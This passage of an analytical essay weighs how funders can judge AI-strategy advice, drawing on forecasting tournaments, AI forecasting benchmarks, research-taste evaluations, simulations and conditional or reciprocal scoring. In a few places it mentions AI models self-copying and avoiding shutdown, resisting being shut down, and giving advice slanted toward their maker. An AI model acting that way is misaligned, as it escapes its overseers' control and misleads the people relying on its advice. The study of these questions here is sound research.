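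This is the most direct evidence that skill at predicting events carries over to predicting the effects of actions. The superforecasters had been selected for their skill at predicting real political events, and some had never played Civilization. Don Moore, a psychologist who had worked on the earlier tournament but not on FOCUS, still doubted that their methods would work everywhere. His research suggested that people who overcome overconfidence in one area may still be overconfident in others.

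The comparison also mixes forecasting records with other advantages. Raytheon BBN's volunteers had no forecasting records, but their lead over the students was more than half as large as the superforecasters'. They worked alone, compared answers with teammates and then revised them, and the superforecasters used a similar process. If this process helped both teams equally, selecting people by their records would explain at most the remaining 0.23 standard deviations of the superforecasters' lead, and part of that could come from their greater experience or from having epidemiologists to consult.

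*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) studied individual differences among people using Raytheon BBN's process. Teams of three spent 12 hours answering 18 "what if" questions about a simulation. When the researchers gave more weight to people who had been accurate about what happened in the original run, the teams' forecasts were very slightly worse than when everyone counted equally. Combining each person's early and late forecasts gave the largest improvement.

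This is weak evidence that accuracy about events doesn't help with "what if" questions, and it gives a funder little reason to change its mind in either direction. The process asked people to identify facts about the original run in background materials, so the accuracy measure may have reflected careful reading more than foresight. The differences between the weighting methods were also tiny.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how many people would catch a simulated disease if 25, 50 or 90 percent of the population received a vaccine. They ran each version of the epidemic 1,000 times to find the true range of outcomes. Across 17 models, accuracy on these questions correlated at 0.45 with accuracy on real-world forecasting questions.

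That figure is halfway between the 0.3 and 0.6 in the illustration, but the 95 percent interval runs from −0.14 to 0.88, so the data are compatible with no link. The models that did well on a broad set of AI benchmarks were also better at forecasting the epidemic, both with the vaccine and without it, so any link may come from general ability. It is also uncertain how far a correlation among AI models applies to people.

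All these experiments were much kinder than AI strategy. The superforecasters' team could run 50 games of Civilization before answering. Ezra Karger, then a graduate student in economics, began by counting how often populations of different sizes had occurred. With six civilizations in each game, he had 300 cases. A funder considering a campaign for an AI law has no such collection of cases. The FOCUS researchers also chose which change to study, so the forecasters didn't have to think of options or decide which outcome would be best.

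Quartz quotes Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist and superforecaster, as saying that superforecasters' skills "don't guarantee that we'll be good decision makers," but that lacking those skills is a serious weakness. FOCUS supports both points. Superforecasters did better on its test, which covered only one necessary part of strategy judgment.

### Relying on one strategist

Funders have to rely on other people's judgment because nobody can become an expert on everything that affects AI strategy. A record with a correlation of 0.21 is still a better guide than a confident manner, which has no correlation at all. One of Nanda's readers pointed out that learning to trust every adviser less doesn't change which one is best. Lower trust should still make people less certain of what they conclude from the advice.

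People sometimes put too much trust in a good forecaster's quick guesses. In *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, Linch describes being asked for a prediction, thinking briefly and answering "I dunno, 10%?" People then treated the number as a fully informed forecast. Linch thought a reasonable person who had spent ten or a hundred times longer on the question should trust their own judgment much more. A forecasting record comes from questions the forecaster considered carefully, so it is weaker evidence that an answer given in conversation is accurate.

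When many people defer to the same strategist, they also share that person's mistakes. *The problem of graceful deference* (Tsvi, 2025) gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Tsvi considers the best strategic thinker on the risk that AGI will cause human extinction. In Tsvi's account, people who deferred to Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. Nobody can check whether more persuasion and less research would have worked better.

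A simple example shows why this can be a bad bargain even when the strategist is better than everyone else. Suppose ten research groups each have to choose an approach to AI safety. A trusted strategist has a 70 percent chance of choosing the right one, while each group has a 60 percent chance if it decides for itself. If the groups' errors are independent of one another and of the strategist's, the results are:

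| How the groups decide | Average number of groups on the right approach | Chance that every group is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All ten decide for themselves | 6.0 | About 0.01% |
| All ten follow the strategist | 7.0 | 30% |
| Seven follow and three decide for themselves | 6.7 | About 2% |

Each group improves its own chances by deferring. But if the problem could be solved by a few groups taking the right approach, the field does much better when some groups don't defer. Real groups read the same essays and hire from the same programs, so their errors are correlated, and deciding separately would help less than it does in the table.

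Deference also makes a consensus look stronger than it is. A donor who hears ten people predict AGI within a decade may count ten independent opinions, even if nine are repeating the tenth. Garfinkel worried about this effect in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, especially among newcomers, who may not know how widely views differ.

Tsvi proposes that people who defer to others should say so. When asked in 2016 why he was studying decision theory, he gave a technical justification. He now wishes he had said he was studying it mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it. Listeners could then have examined Yudkowsky's reasons instead of assuming that many people had reached the same conclusion independently. Disclosing deference would help a donor count opinions correctly, but it wouldn't by itself spread researchers across more approaches. To encourage that spread, Tsvi suggests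 that people be more open to kinds of work they are skeptical of or unsuited to.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that people had deferred to Yudkowsky on the wrong task. Dai thought him good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a direction. Dai listed several choices that had seemed mistaken at the time, including the belief that a small team could win the race to build AGI while making it safe. Tsvi replied that good explanations of the background are strong evidence of strategic skill. But if Dai is right, researchers could have learned about the dangers from Yudkowsky and looked elsewhere for advice on what to do about them.

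## AI systems with forecasting records as strategic advisers

The best AI forecasting systems now predict short-term events about as well as the best human forecasters. Researchers can test an AI system on far more questions than a person could answer, so they can be more confident that its record reflects skill rather than luck. A funder who asks such a system whether a bill will pass may also want to ask it which grants to make, but there is much less evidence that its skill extends to strategy.

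### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest for AI forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes a system that collects new questions daily from nine sources, regularly gathers forecasts from AI models and people, and scores them once the answers are known. Epoch AI points out that models can't have learned the answers in training because they forecast events that haven't happened yet.

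Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates by filling templates with data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters usually see the market's price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due, which shows how likely the crowd thought the event was.

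In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system now ranked above them on market questions too. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected overall parity for November.

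The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. Superforecasters last took part in July 2024 and answered none of the questions that the latest models answered, so the institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty. This extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's (lower scores are better). *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that superforecasters scored 0.083 on 57 market questions and the market scored 0.100. The superforecasters therefore beat the market by 0.017, while Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on other questions. Cassi's lead is real only if the market was equally hard to beat on both sets of questions.

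Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, raised another objection in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. The benchmark therefore probably understates what a team of them can do. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

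### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by having professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer the same questions at the same time. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals and those of the ten best bots, then compares the two teams. On a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability of yes / professionals' probability of yes)

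Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest scores on December 1. The last column converts each average into the typical gap between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability compared with the professionals' |
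|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals still led in summer 2026, but by so little that chance could easily explain their lead (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the bots could have been somewhat better or worse than the professionals. Four professionals outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a funder who picked an ordinary bot would get much worse forecasts than the top ten produced.

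In another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in late August, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with a company that makes one of the leading bots. By November the blogger Scott Alexander was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus results are better evidence that they equal top humans than that they beat them.

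### Copying the market

A system could do well on market questions by repeating the price it sees. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices included in its instructions. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market data.

Dominus tested how many ForecastBench entries added information beyond the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each passes an uncorrected test, which is reasonable to use here because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis.

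The figure of 442 is somewhat unfair to the entrants. It appears to rest on the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price they had seen. But a comparison with the older price gives a similar picture, since 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it. ForecastBench reports accuracy as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better:

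| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The models in the second row were barely better than someone who always said 50 percent. They lack the search tools of the leading systems, so we can't infer from this result how Cassi's system would perform without a market price, but it does show how much of a model's apparent skill can come from the crowd. No market gives the probability that a particular grant will reduce AI risk, so a funder should want to see a system's record on questions that have no market price.

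### How an AI system's record differs from a person's

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70 percent while another says 60 percent. It would take about 500 independent questions of this kind to show reliably that the first is more accurate. Few people will ever answer that many. But when Alexander tried a commercial AI forecaster for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, each forecast took five minutes and cost $8, so 500 would cost $4,000.

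AI systems can also write forecasting questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and resolve them a few months later. A human expert who checked 100 of them found four errors. More capable models forecast better, with Brier scores of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.179 for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

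Luck still matters with thousands of questions, because the results may be related. Bosse and colleagues' set, for example, included 121 questions about diplomacy over the Gaza war. If the average correlation between all 1,499 results were only 0.01, they would provide about as much information as 94 independent results, by the formula used earlier for grants.

Researchers can also run an AI system on the same case many times. Each fresh copy starts from the same state, whereas a person would remember their earlier answers. Averaging the answers reduces random variation in the forecasts but doesn't correct a mistake that every copy makes, and the event itself still happens only once. A funder could run the system with and without a proposed grant in the description to measure how much the forecast changes. This would show what effect the system predicts the grant will have, but not whether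 the prediction is right.

An AI system's forecasting record goes out of date faster than a person's, because companies replace their models every few months, while a person who has forecast well for ten years is still much the same forecaster. By the time anyone can score a model's five-year forecasts, the company will probably have withdrawn it.

Developers can try to get around this by testing new models on old questions. But the model may have learned the answers in training, or a search may return a page that somebody edited after the event. Even small leaks can change how a model compares with human forecasters. Before the parity announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that superforecasters led a model that scored 0.102 by 0.017 Brier points. A model with that score could have closed the gap by finding the answers to one question in six.

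Bosse and colleagues limited the problem by saving the results of their web research before the events occurred, so that later models could forecast from the same evidence. This works for questions that resolve within a few months. To test ten-year forecasts the same way, researchers would need evidence saved ten years ago and a capable model trained on nothing newer.

Questions that resolve quickly are therefore the main source of feedback for both training and testing AI forecasters. The answer to about 71 percent of Bosse and colleagues' questions was no, so a model could improve its score by learning that most proposed changes don't happen soon. Metaculus also reminds its own bots in their instructions that the world usually changes slowly. Sempere warned that the habit of expecting little change could spoil human forecasters' long-range judgment. Developers who reward a model for short-range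 accuracy could strengthen this habit in every copy of the model.

Alexander ran into this problem when he asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centers. One gave 1 percent and the other 2.2 percent. People in his movement were putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside the range where these systems are reliable, but admitted that rejecting them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his views was "a bad look."

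He had a good reason for doubt, since superforecasters with excellent general records had underestimated AI progress. But that reason would apply equally if the systems had given the treaty a 60 percent chance. A funder can avoid selective trust by deciding, before seeing the answers, which questions a system is qualified to answer.

The forecasts also don't answer the donors' main question. A campaign that raised the chance of the treaty from 1 percent to 2 percent would probably still fail, but it could be worth more than one that raised the chance of a minor law from 60 percent to 70 percent. Alexander considers it unsettled how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. He has pointed out that people can ask an AI system what an action would cause, but there may be no way to grade the answer afterward.

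### Measuring the choice of experiments

Choosing experiments is another form of judgment that was hard to score. Researchers call it part of "research taste," along with choosing problems and interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduced a way to score it numerically.

TasteVal has eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model then proposes the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Because every participant has the same coding agent, differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

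Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If that attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

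AI systems can therefore exceed experts at a kind of judgment that once seemed a matter of taste. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the learning environment kind. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and a higher score is better by definition. The practice data resemble the data used for the final score. The model can also try two approaches to the same problem and keep the better one, which a funder can't do with five years of grants.

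The models became less efficient when the score was hidden. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress, as often happens in real research. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn still had a final score, hidden from the models, but a researcher testing strategy judgment would have none.

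The models also did less than the strongest human experts to check whether an improvement was real. Those experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This did little harm in TasteVal, where scores were fairly consistent between runs, but a strategist with the same habit would learn false lessons from grants that succeeded by luck.

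TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether the model can decide what is worth working on, which is the part of taste closest to strategy. Other researchers have tried to measure this by using people's choices as the answer key. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI systems with what human researchers in the same areas went on to publish, and found that the AI systems fell well short. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. A model scores well if it prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers. Human researchers agree with the test's answer key about 77 percent of the time.

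Both tests would penalize a system for spotting an important problem the field had overlooked. A similar test for strategy could show that an AI system agrees with leading strategists, but donors have little evidence that those strategists are right.

### Testing AI strategists without perfect verification

Some people who want to build AI strategists argue that the lack of a perfect test is no reason to give up. AI systems have become good at parts of programming that are hard to check, as well as at problems with known answers. Human strategists are hard to check too, and most prominent ones would probably refuse to be tested. On this view, an AI strategist only has to be better than the people donors already rely on. Donors could begin with small tasks and trust the system more if it did well.

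This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject AI advice because it can't be fully verified but accept a famous person's advice without any verification. It explains less convincingly how the AI system would acquire the skill, because the system would still need Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them.

Replacing a human strategist with an AI system doesn't make the environment more valid. If small accidents will decide how AI development turns out, no adviser can foresee the result. An AI system might make better use of whatever regularities exist, since it can read about far more laws, companies and technologies than any person could. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week.

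The lack of opportunity to learn is the greater obstacle. Programmers eventually get some feedback even on qualities of code that no automatic test measures, because badly designed code breaks or becomes hard to change. In strategy, an AI system can practice predicting benchmark results and votes in Congress, but its developers can't reward it for correctly judging a grant's long-run effect, because they don't know the right answer.

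Starting with small tasks doesn't solve this, because an AI system's expertise may be fractionated, as a person's can be. The system could be good at the short-term tasks that donors can check soonest, such as predicting whether a grantee will finish a project, but have no skill at long-run strategy.

AI companies also have a stake in AI policy. A company's model could forecast elections accurately and still give slanted advice about whether governments should regulate that company, and its forecasting record wouldn't reveal the slant. Donors could compare answers from several companies' models, but those companies share some interests, such as avoiding costly regulation.

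An AI system can still help with strategy even if donors don't trust its overall judgment. De Neufville argues that decision makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it, as well as its probability, and that asking human forecasters about every alternative is usually too slow and expensive. A funder could ask an AI system for 50 alternatives to a planned grant and the strongest objections to each. If one alternative is better than anything the staff had considered, they can examine the reasons for it themselves, whatever the system's forecasting record.

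## Ways to give strategists better feedback

Nobody can rerun the development of AI to see which strategy would have worked best, but strategists can get substitutes for some of the feedback they lack. Simulations produce results quickly, some near-term questions get real answers within a few years, and other people can judge a strategy or the thinking behind it. How much a strategist learns from a substitute depends on how closely it matches what the strategist wants to know.

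### Simulated experience

Strategists see too few results to learn how much depends on chance, but a computer can show them thousands of simulated results in an afternoon. *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) tested whether seeing such results improves people's judgments of probability. In the first experiment, participants answered seven well-known probability problems with and without watching simulated outcomes one after another. In the second, they made investment decisions using a regression analysis, a statistical estimate of how one quantity varies with another.

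After watching the simulations, even people with little knowledge of statistics judged the probabilities accurately, and many preferred simulations to descriptions. An earlier version of the paper, Hogarth and Soyer's *Experiencing simulated outcomes* (2010), explains that the first experiment allowed comparisons between different people and between answers from the same person. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due only to better statisticians having seen the simulations.

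The Monty Hall problem shows how watching outcomes can help. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant the remaining one. Most people stick with their first choice, but switching wins two times out of three. Someone who watches 100 simulated games will see switching win about 67 times and doesn't need to follow the proof. According to *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, even simulating the game mentally made correct answers much more common.

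Psychologists may have underestimated people by rarely letting them learn from a series of outcomes. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) analyzed 604 experiments. Before Kahneman's school became influential in the 1970s, researchers often let participants learn this way and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. After 1974, most researchers described problems in words, and they found many more errors.

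A funder could use simulations to teach its staff how easily luck can be mistaken for skill. Staff who watched 1,000 simulated people make ten decisions each by coin toss would see about 170 of them get at least seven right, and might then be less impressed by a colleague who got seven out of ten right. Karger and colleagues also recommend simulated worlds for practice with probabilities below 1 percent.

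But people may not apply what they learn from a simulation elsewhere. When researchers had people play the Monty Hall game repeatedly on a computer, the players quickly learned to switch doors. They then read the classic version of the problem and went back to sticking with their first door. Staff who have learned about luck from a simulation might likewise overlook it when they read a grantee's report.

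Designers of AI strategy simulations don't know the right probabilities, as designers of coin-toss and game-show simulations do. Hogarth and colleagues describe the simulations in these experiments as deliberately kind environments and report that participants were both confident and accurate. A simulation built on wrong probabilities could make people just as confident in inaccurate judgments.

### AI tabletop exercises

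Tabletop exercises and wargames are meant to give strategists experience of situations that haven't happened yet. Players take the parts of AI companies, governments and safety researchers. A facilitator announces a development, such as a model that can run a company's research without human help. The players choose their moves, and the facilitator decides what happens next. The players see results within hours instead of years, and can play again to try a different move.

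Those results depend on what the designer believes. Suppose a designer thinks a rival government would honor an agreement to pause AI development 80 percent of the time, but the true figure is 30 percent. Someone who proposes a pause in ten games will see about eight of the agreements hold. The typical random error in the player's estimate falls from 13 percentage points after ten games to 4 after 100, but the estimate will still be about 50 points too high. The exercise has created a new mismatch between the learning setting and the target setting, and practice makes the player more confident in the wrong estimate.

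Players' choices can be more informative than the facilitator's rulings. A former official playing a government may refuse a deal that the designer expected any government to accept. Such surprises help strategists think of options and notice considerations they had missed. Organizers can also run an exercise several times with rules written by people who disagree. If a move succeeds under only one set of rules, its success probably reflects the assumptions of the person who wrote them.

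Imagined cases can contribute to expertise. Kahneman and Klein attribute fire commanders' skill to more than a decade of "real and virtual experience," and suggest that commanders have probably imagined many more fires than they have fought. But commanders also fight real fires and can use them to correct what they imagined. A player who has learned from a game how governments behave during a pause in AI development has no real pause to compare it with.

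A simulation can be useful even if its designer doesn't know the right strategy. In *Cognitive Transformation Theory*, Klein and Baxter (2006) argue that people often have to lose confidence in a mistaken belief before they can learn a better one. Experts find this especially hard because they are good at explaining away evidence against their beliefs. Klein and Baxter describe a two-day program that began with managers running a simulation of their own business, designed to make them fail in the same ways they were failing at work. On the second day, the managers tried again with new ideas. An AI exercise could similarly make a strategist's favorite plan fail in a way the strategist admits is plausible.

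Klein and Baxter also warn that clear feedback in training can be harmful. Rapid feedback from an instructor helps students improve during a course, but they may come to depend on it, never learn to find and interpret feedback for themselves, and do worse when the instructor is gone. This is a serious problem for AI strategists, because no instructor will explain the results of their real decisions.

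Some experimental evidence supports the warning. In *Feedback specificity, information processing, and transfer of training*, Goodman, Wood and Chen (2011) studied 48 trainees running a simulated furniture factory. Trainees who received less specific feedback thought more deliberately about the task and encountered more of its difficult conditions, and both affected how well their training transferred. The two groups learned different things, so the results don't mean that vague feedback is always better. As a compromise, a facilitator could ask players what they think caused a result, and what evidence would change their minds, before explaining the result.

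### Near-term questions that divide long-term views

Strategists can't wait until 2100 to learn who was right about the risk from AI, but they could look for earlier events about which the two sides make different predictions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find such events in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could change their minds.

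The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median skeptic 80 hours. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well. They still disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Several people said they had changed their forecasts because of news about AI, not the discussions.

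Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would have answers by 2030. Every two weeks the researchers chose about 11 of the most promising, and participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each. The researchers then developed the best few into more careful questions, which took about an hour each.

The researchers compared questions by how much each answer would change a person's forecast and how likely that answer was. In one of their examples, Alice sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 35 percent chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast would rise to 28 percent if it did and fall to 15.7 percent if it didn't, so the answer would move her by an average of 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 percentage points. The project's own measure used logarithms, because the researchers thought a change from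 0.1 to 0.2 percent was often more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent.

The table gives the median answers to five questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the forecasts in a row don't always average to the group's overall forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (worried / skeptics) | Worried group's risk forecast if it happens / if not | Skeptics' risk forecast if it happens / if not |
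|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

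The question in the first row was the best for bringing the two sides together. A yes answer would multiply the skeptics' risk forecast by ten, but they thought that answer very unlikely. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 percent. Economic growth, a common topic in debates about AI, would barely change either side's forecast.

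Skeptics could not consistently have expected their forecasts to change much. A person's current forecast has to equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1 percent therefore can't expect more than a 10 percent chance of moving to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of that move already contributes 0.1 percent to the average. The skeptics might still change their minds a great deal if something they consider nearly impossible happens.

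The two groups also disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030, and no event before then could settle that disagreement. Both thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40 percent and the skeptics at 30 percent.

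Interviewing experts may produce more informative forecasting questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three skilled forecasters about events that would change their estimates of AI risk, then turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters estimated how much the answer to each question would change their own view of the risk. The researchers compared some of the 75 with popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. But the process took a lot of work, and the size of the advantage is uncertain because only eight forecasters judged the questions.

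An event may also fail to change someone's mind even if they predicted it would, because people may imagine different versions of the same event. Someone worried about AI who reads "an AI resists being shut down" may picture it defying a government, while a skeptic pictures a harmless technicality. When the event happens, each side can decide that it wasn't the version they had in mind. Strategists can make it harder to dismiss the event this way by writing down in advance which answers to a forecasting question would lead them to move money or change a policy.

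An answer can also be hard to use without an explanation. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* praises the adversarial collaboration for looking for the sources of disagreement, but argues that the collaboration's questions still don't help readers improve their own models of the world. A funder who learns that evaluators found a dangerous ability will need to know why it appeared before choosing a response.

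### Conditional forecasts on actions

A funder considering X can ask forecasters, "If we do X, will Y happen?" and "If we don't do X, will Y happen?" Organizers score the forecast whose condition comes true and cancel the other. This brings forecasting closer to strategy, because the difference between the two forecasts looks like an estimate of what X would change.

Canceling a forecast is a weakness because forecasters can influence which forecast is canceled. Suppose a forecaster dislikes a project and says it has a 5 percent chance of success with a grant, while privately believing the chance is 50 percent. If the funder turns the project down as a result, nobody will score that forecast.

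Even honest and accurate forecasts can mislead the funder. Imagine that a government may require safety tests for AI models, and that there is an even chance that AI will soon start behaving in alarming ways. Legislators are more likely to pass the law if it does:

| | AI behaves alarmingly | AI stays calm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a serious accident with the law | 30% | 5% |
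| Chance of a serious accident without the law | 40% | 10% |

The law makes an accident less likely whether AI is behaving alarmingly (30 percent instead of 40) or calmly (5 percent instead of 10). But if the law passes, there is an 80 percent chance that AI is behaving alarmingly, so the chance of an accident is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5, or 25 percent. If it doesn't pass, there is only a 20 percent chance that AI is behaving alarmingly, so the chance of an accident is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10, or 16 percent. Perfectly calibrated forecasters would therefore give a higher chance of an accident with the law than without it, and a funder might conclude that the law was dangerous.

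To find the law's effect, the funder has to compare the same mix of situations with and without it. If the two situations are equally likely, the law would reduce the risk from 25 percent to 17.5 percent. The adversarial collaboration had a similar problem. Most participants seem to have considered everything they would learn about the world from an event, so we can't tell from their answers whether they thought a regulation would itself make AI safer.

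A funder can remove this problem for small projects by using a lottery. It could take 40 proposals that its staff find equally promising, ask for forecasts of how each would turn out with and without funding, and fund 20 at random. Because the selection doesn't depend on a project's prospects, the funder can score the with-funding forecasts on the funded projects and the without-funding forecasts on the rest.

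Forty proposals would usually be enough to detect a very large effect, such as a rise in the success rate from 30 to 70 percent. The typical random error in the difference would be about 15 percentage points, so an effect of 10 points would be easy to miss. The funder would also need to track the projects it rejected.

### Scoring without outcomes

Some strategic questions won't have answers for decades, and others may never have any. Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring, in which organizers randomly divide excellent forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median judgment. The teams can find out within days how well they predicted each other's judgment, even if the question is about a pandemic 25 years away or which of several policies would reduce risk most.

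In theory, a forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and accurate should try to work out the right answer, because the other team will probably be close to it. This works only if the rules prevent teams from colluding or settling on an easy guess. Karger and colleagues also suggest asking each forecaster for their own forecast. They report that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy scores are highly correlated, at least in the short run.

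That correlation is encouraging, but it comes from questions whose answers are already known. Reciprocal scoring can't reveal a mistake that both teams share. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a median 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who predicted that their median would be 40 percent would have had a squared error of 0.14, compared with almost zero for someone who said 2 percent. But AI reached that level, so an ordinary forecast of 40 percent would have earned a Brier score of 0.36, far better than the 0.96 for a forecast of 2 percent.

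A forecaster who believed 40 percent could have done well on both measures by forecasting 40 percent and predicting that the others would say 2 percent. A funder should therefore look into large gaps between a person's two answers instead of relying on the reciprocal score alone. Karger and colleagues treat such scores as imperfect substitutes for accuracy, and trust them only where they have been shown to reduce errors or help predict real events.

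Another proposal is to have a more trusted judge grade today's strategies in the future. A person or an AI system would recommend a strategy now, and everyone would agree that in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator available will grade it on a numerical scale. The grading could instead wait until an AI system meets an agreed standard of trustworthiness. In the meantime, forecasters would predict the grade, which would give the strategist an early estimate.

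A later AI evaluator would know much more about how AI developed and might be better at working out what caused what. But it still couldn't observe what would have happened under a different strategy. It might also judge decisions by their results, as people do. Organizers could reduce this bias by asking it to grade the strategy using only what people knew at the time. The evaluator might also favor the company that built it.

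Catastrophe creates a further problem because it may leave nobody to assign a grade. Suppose a bold strategy has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and otherwise earns 90 points out of 100, while a cautious one has a 1 percent chance and otherwise earns 80. If forecasters predict only the grades given when no catastrophe occurs, they will rate the bold strategy higher, at 90 to 80. Counting a catastrophe as zero reverses the order, with expected grades of 72 for the bold strategy and 79 for the cautious one, but in practice forecasters would never lose points for ignoring the risk of catastrophe.

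### Judging how people decide

Since good decisions can turn out badly, a funder can also examine how its staff made their decisions. The simplest way is to have them write a record before acting that lists the options considered, the expected results with probabilities, the strongest reason against the choice, and what would count as a sign of failure.

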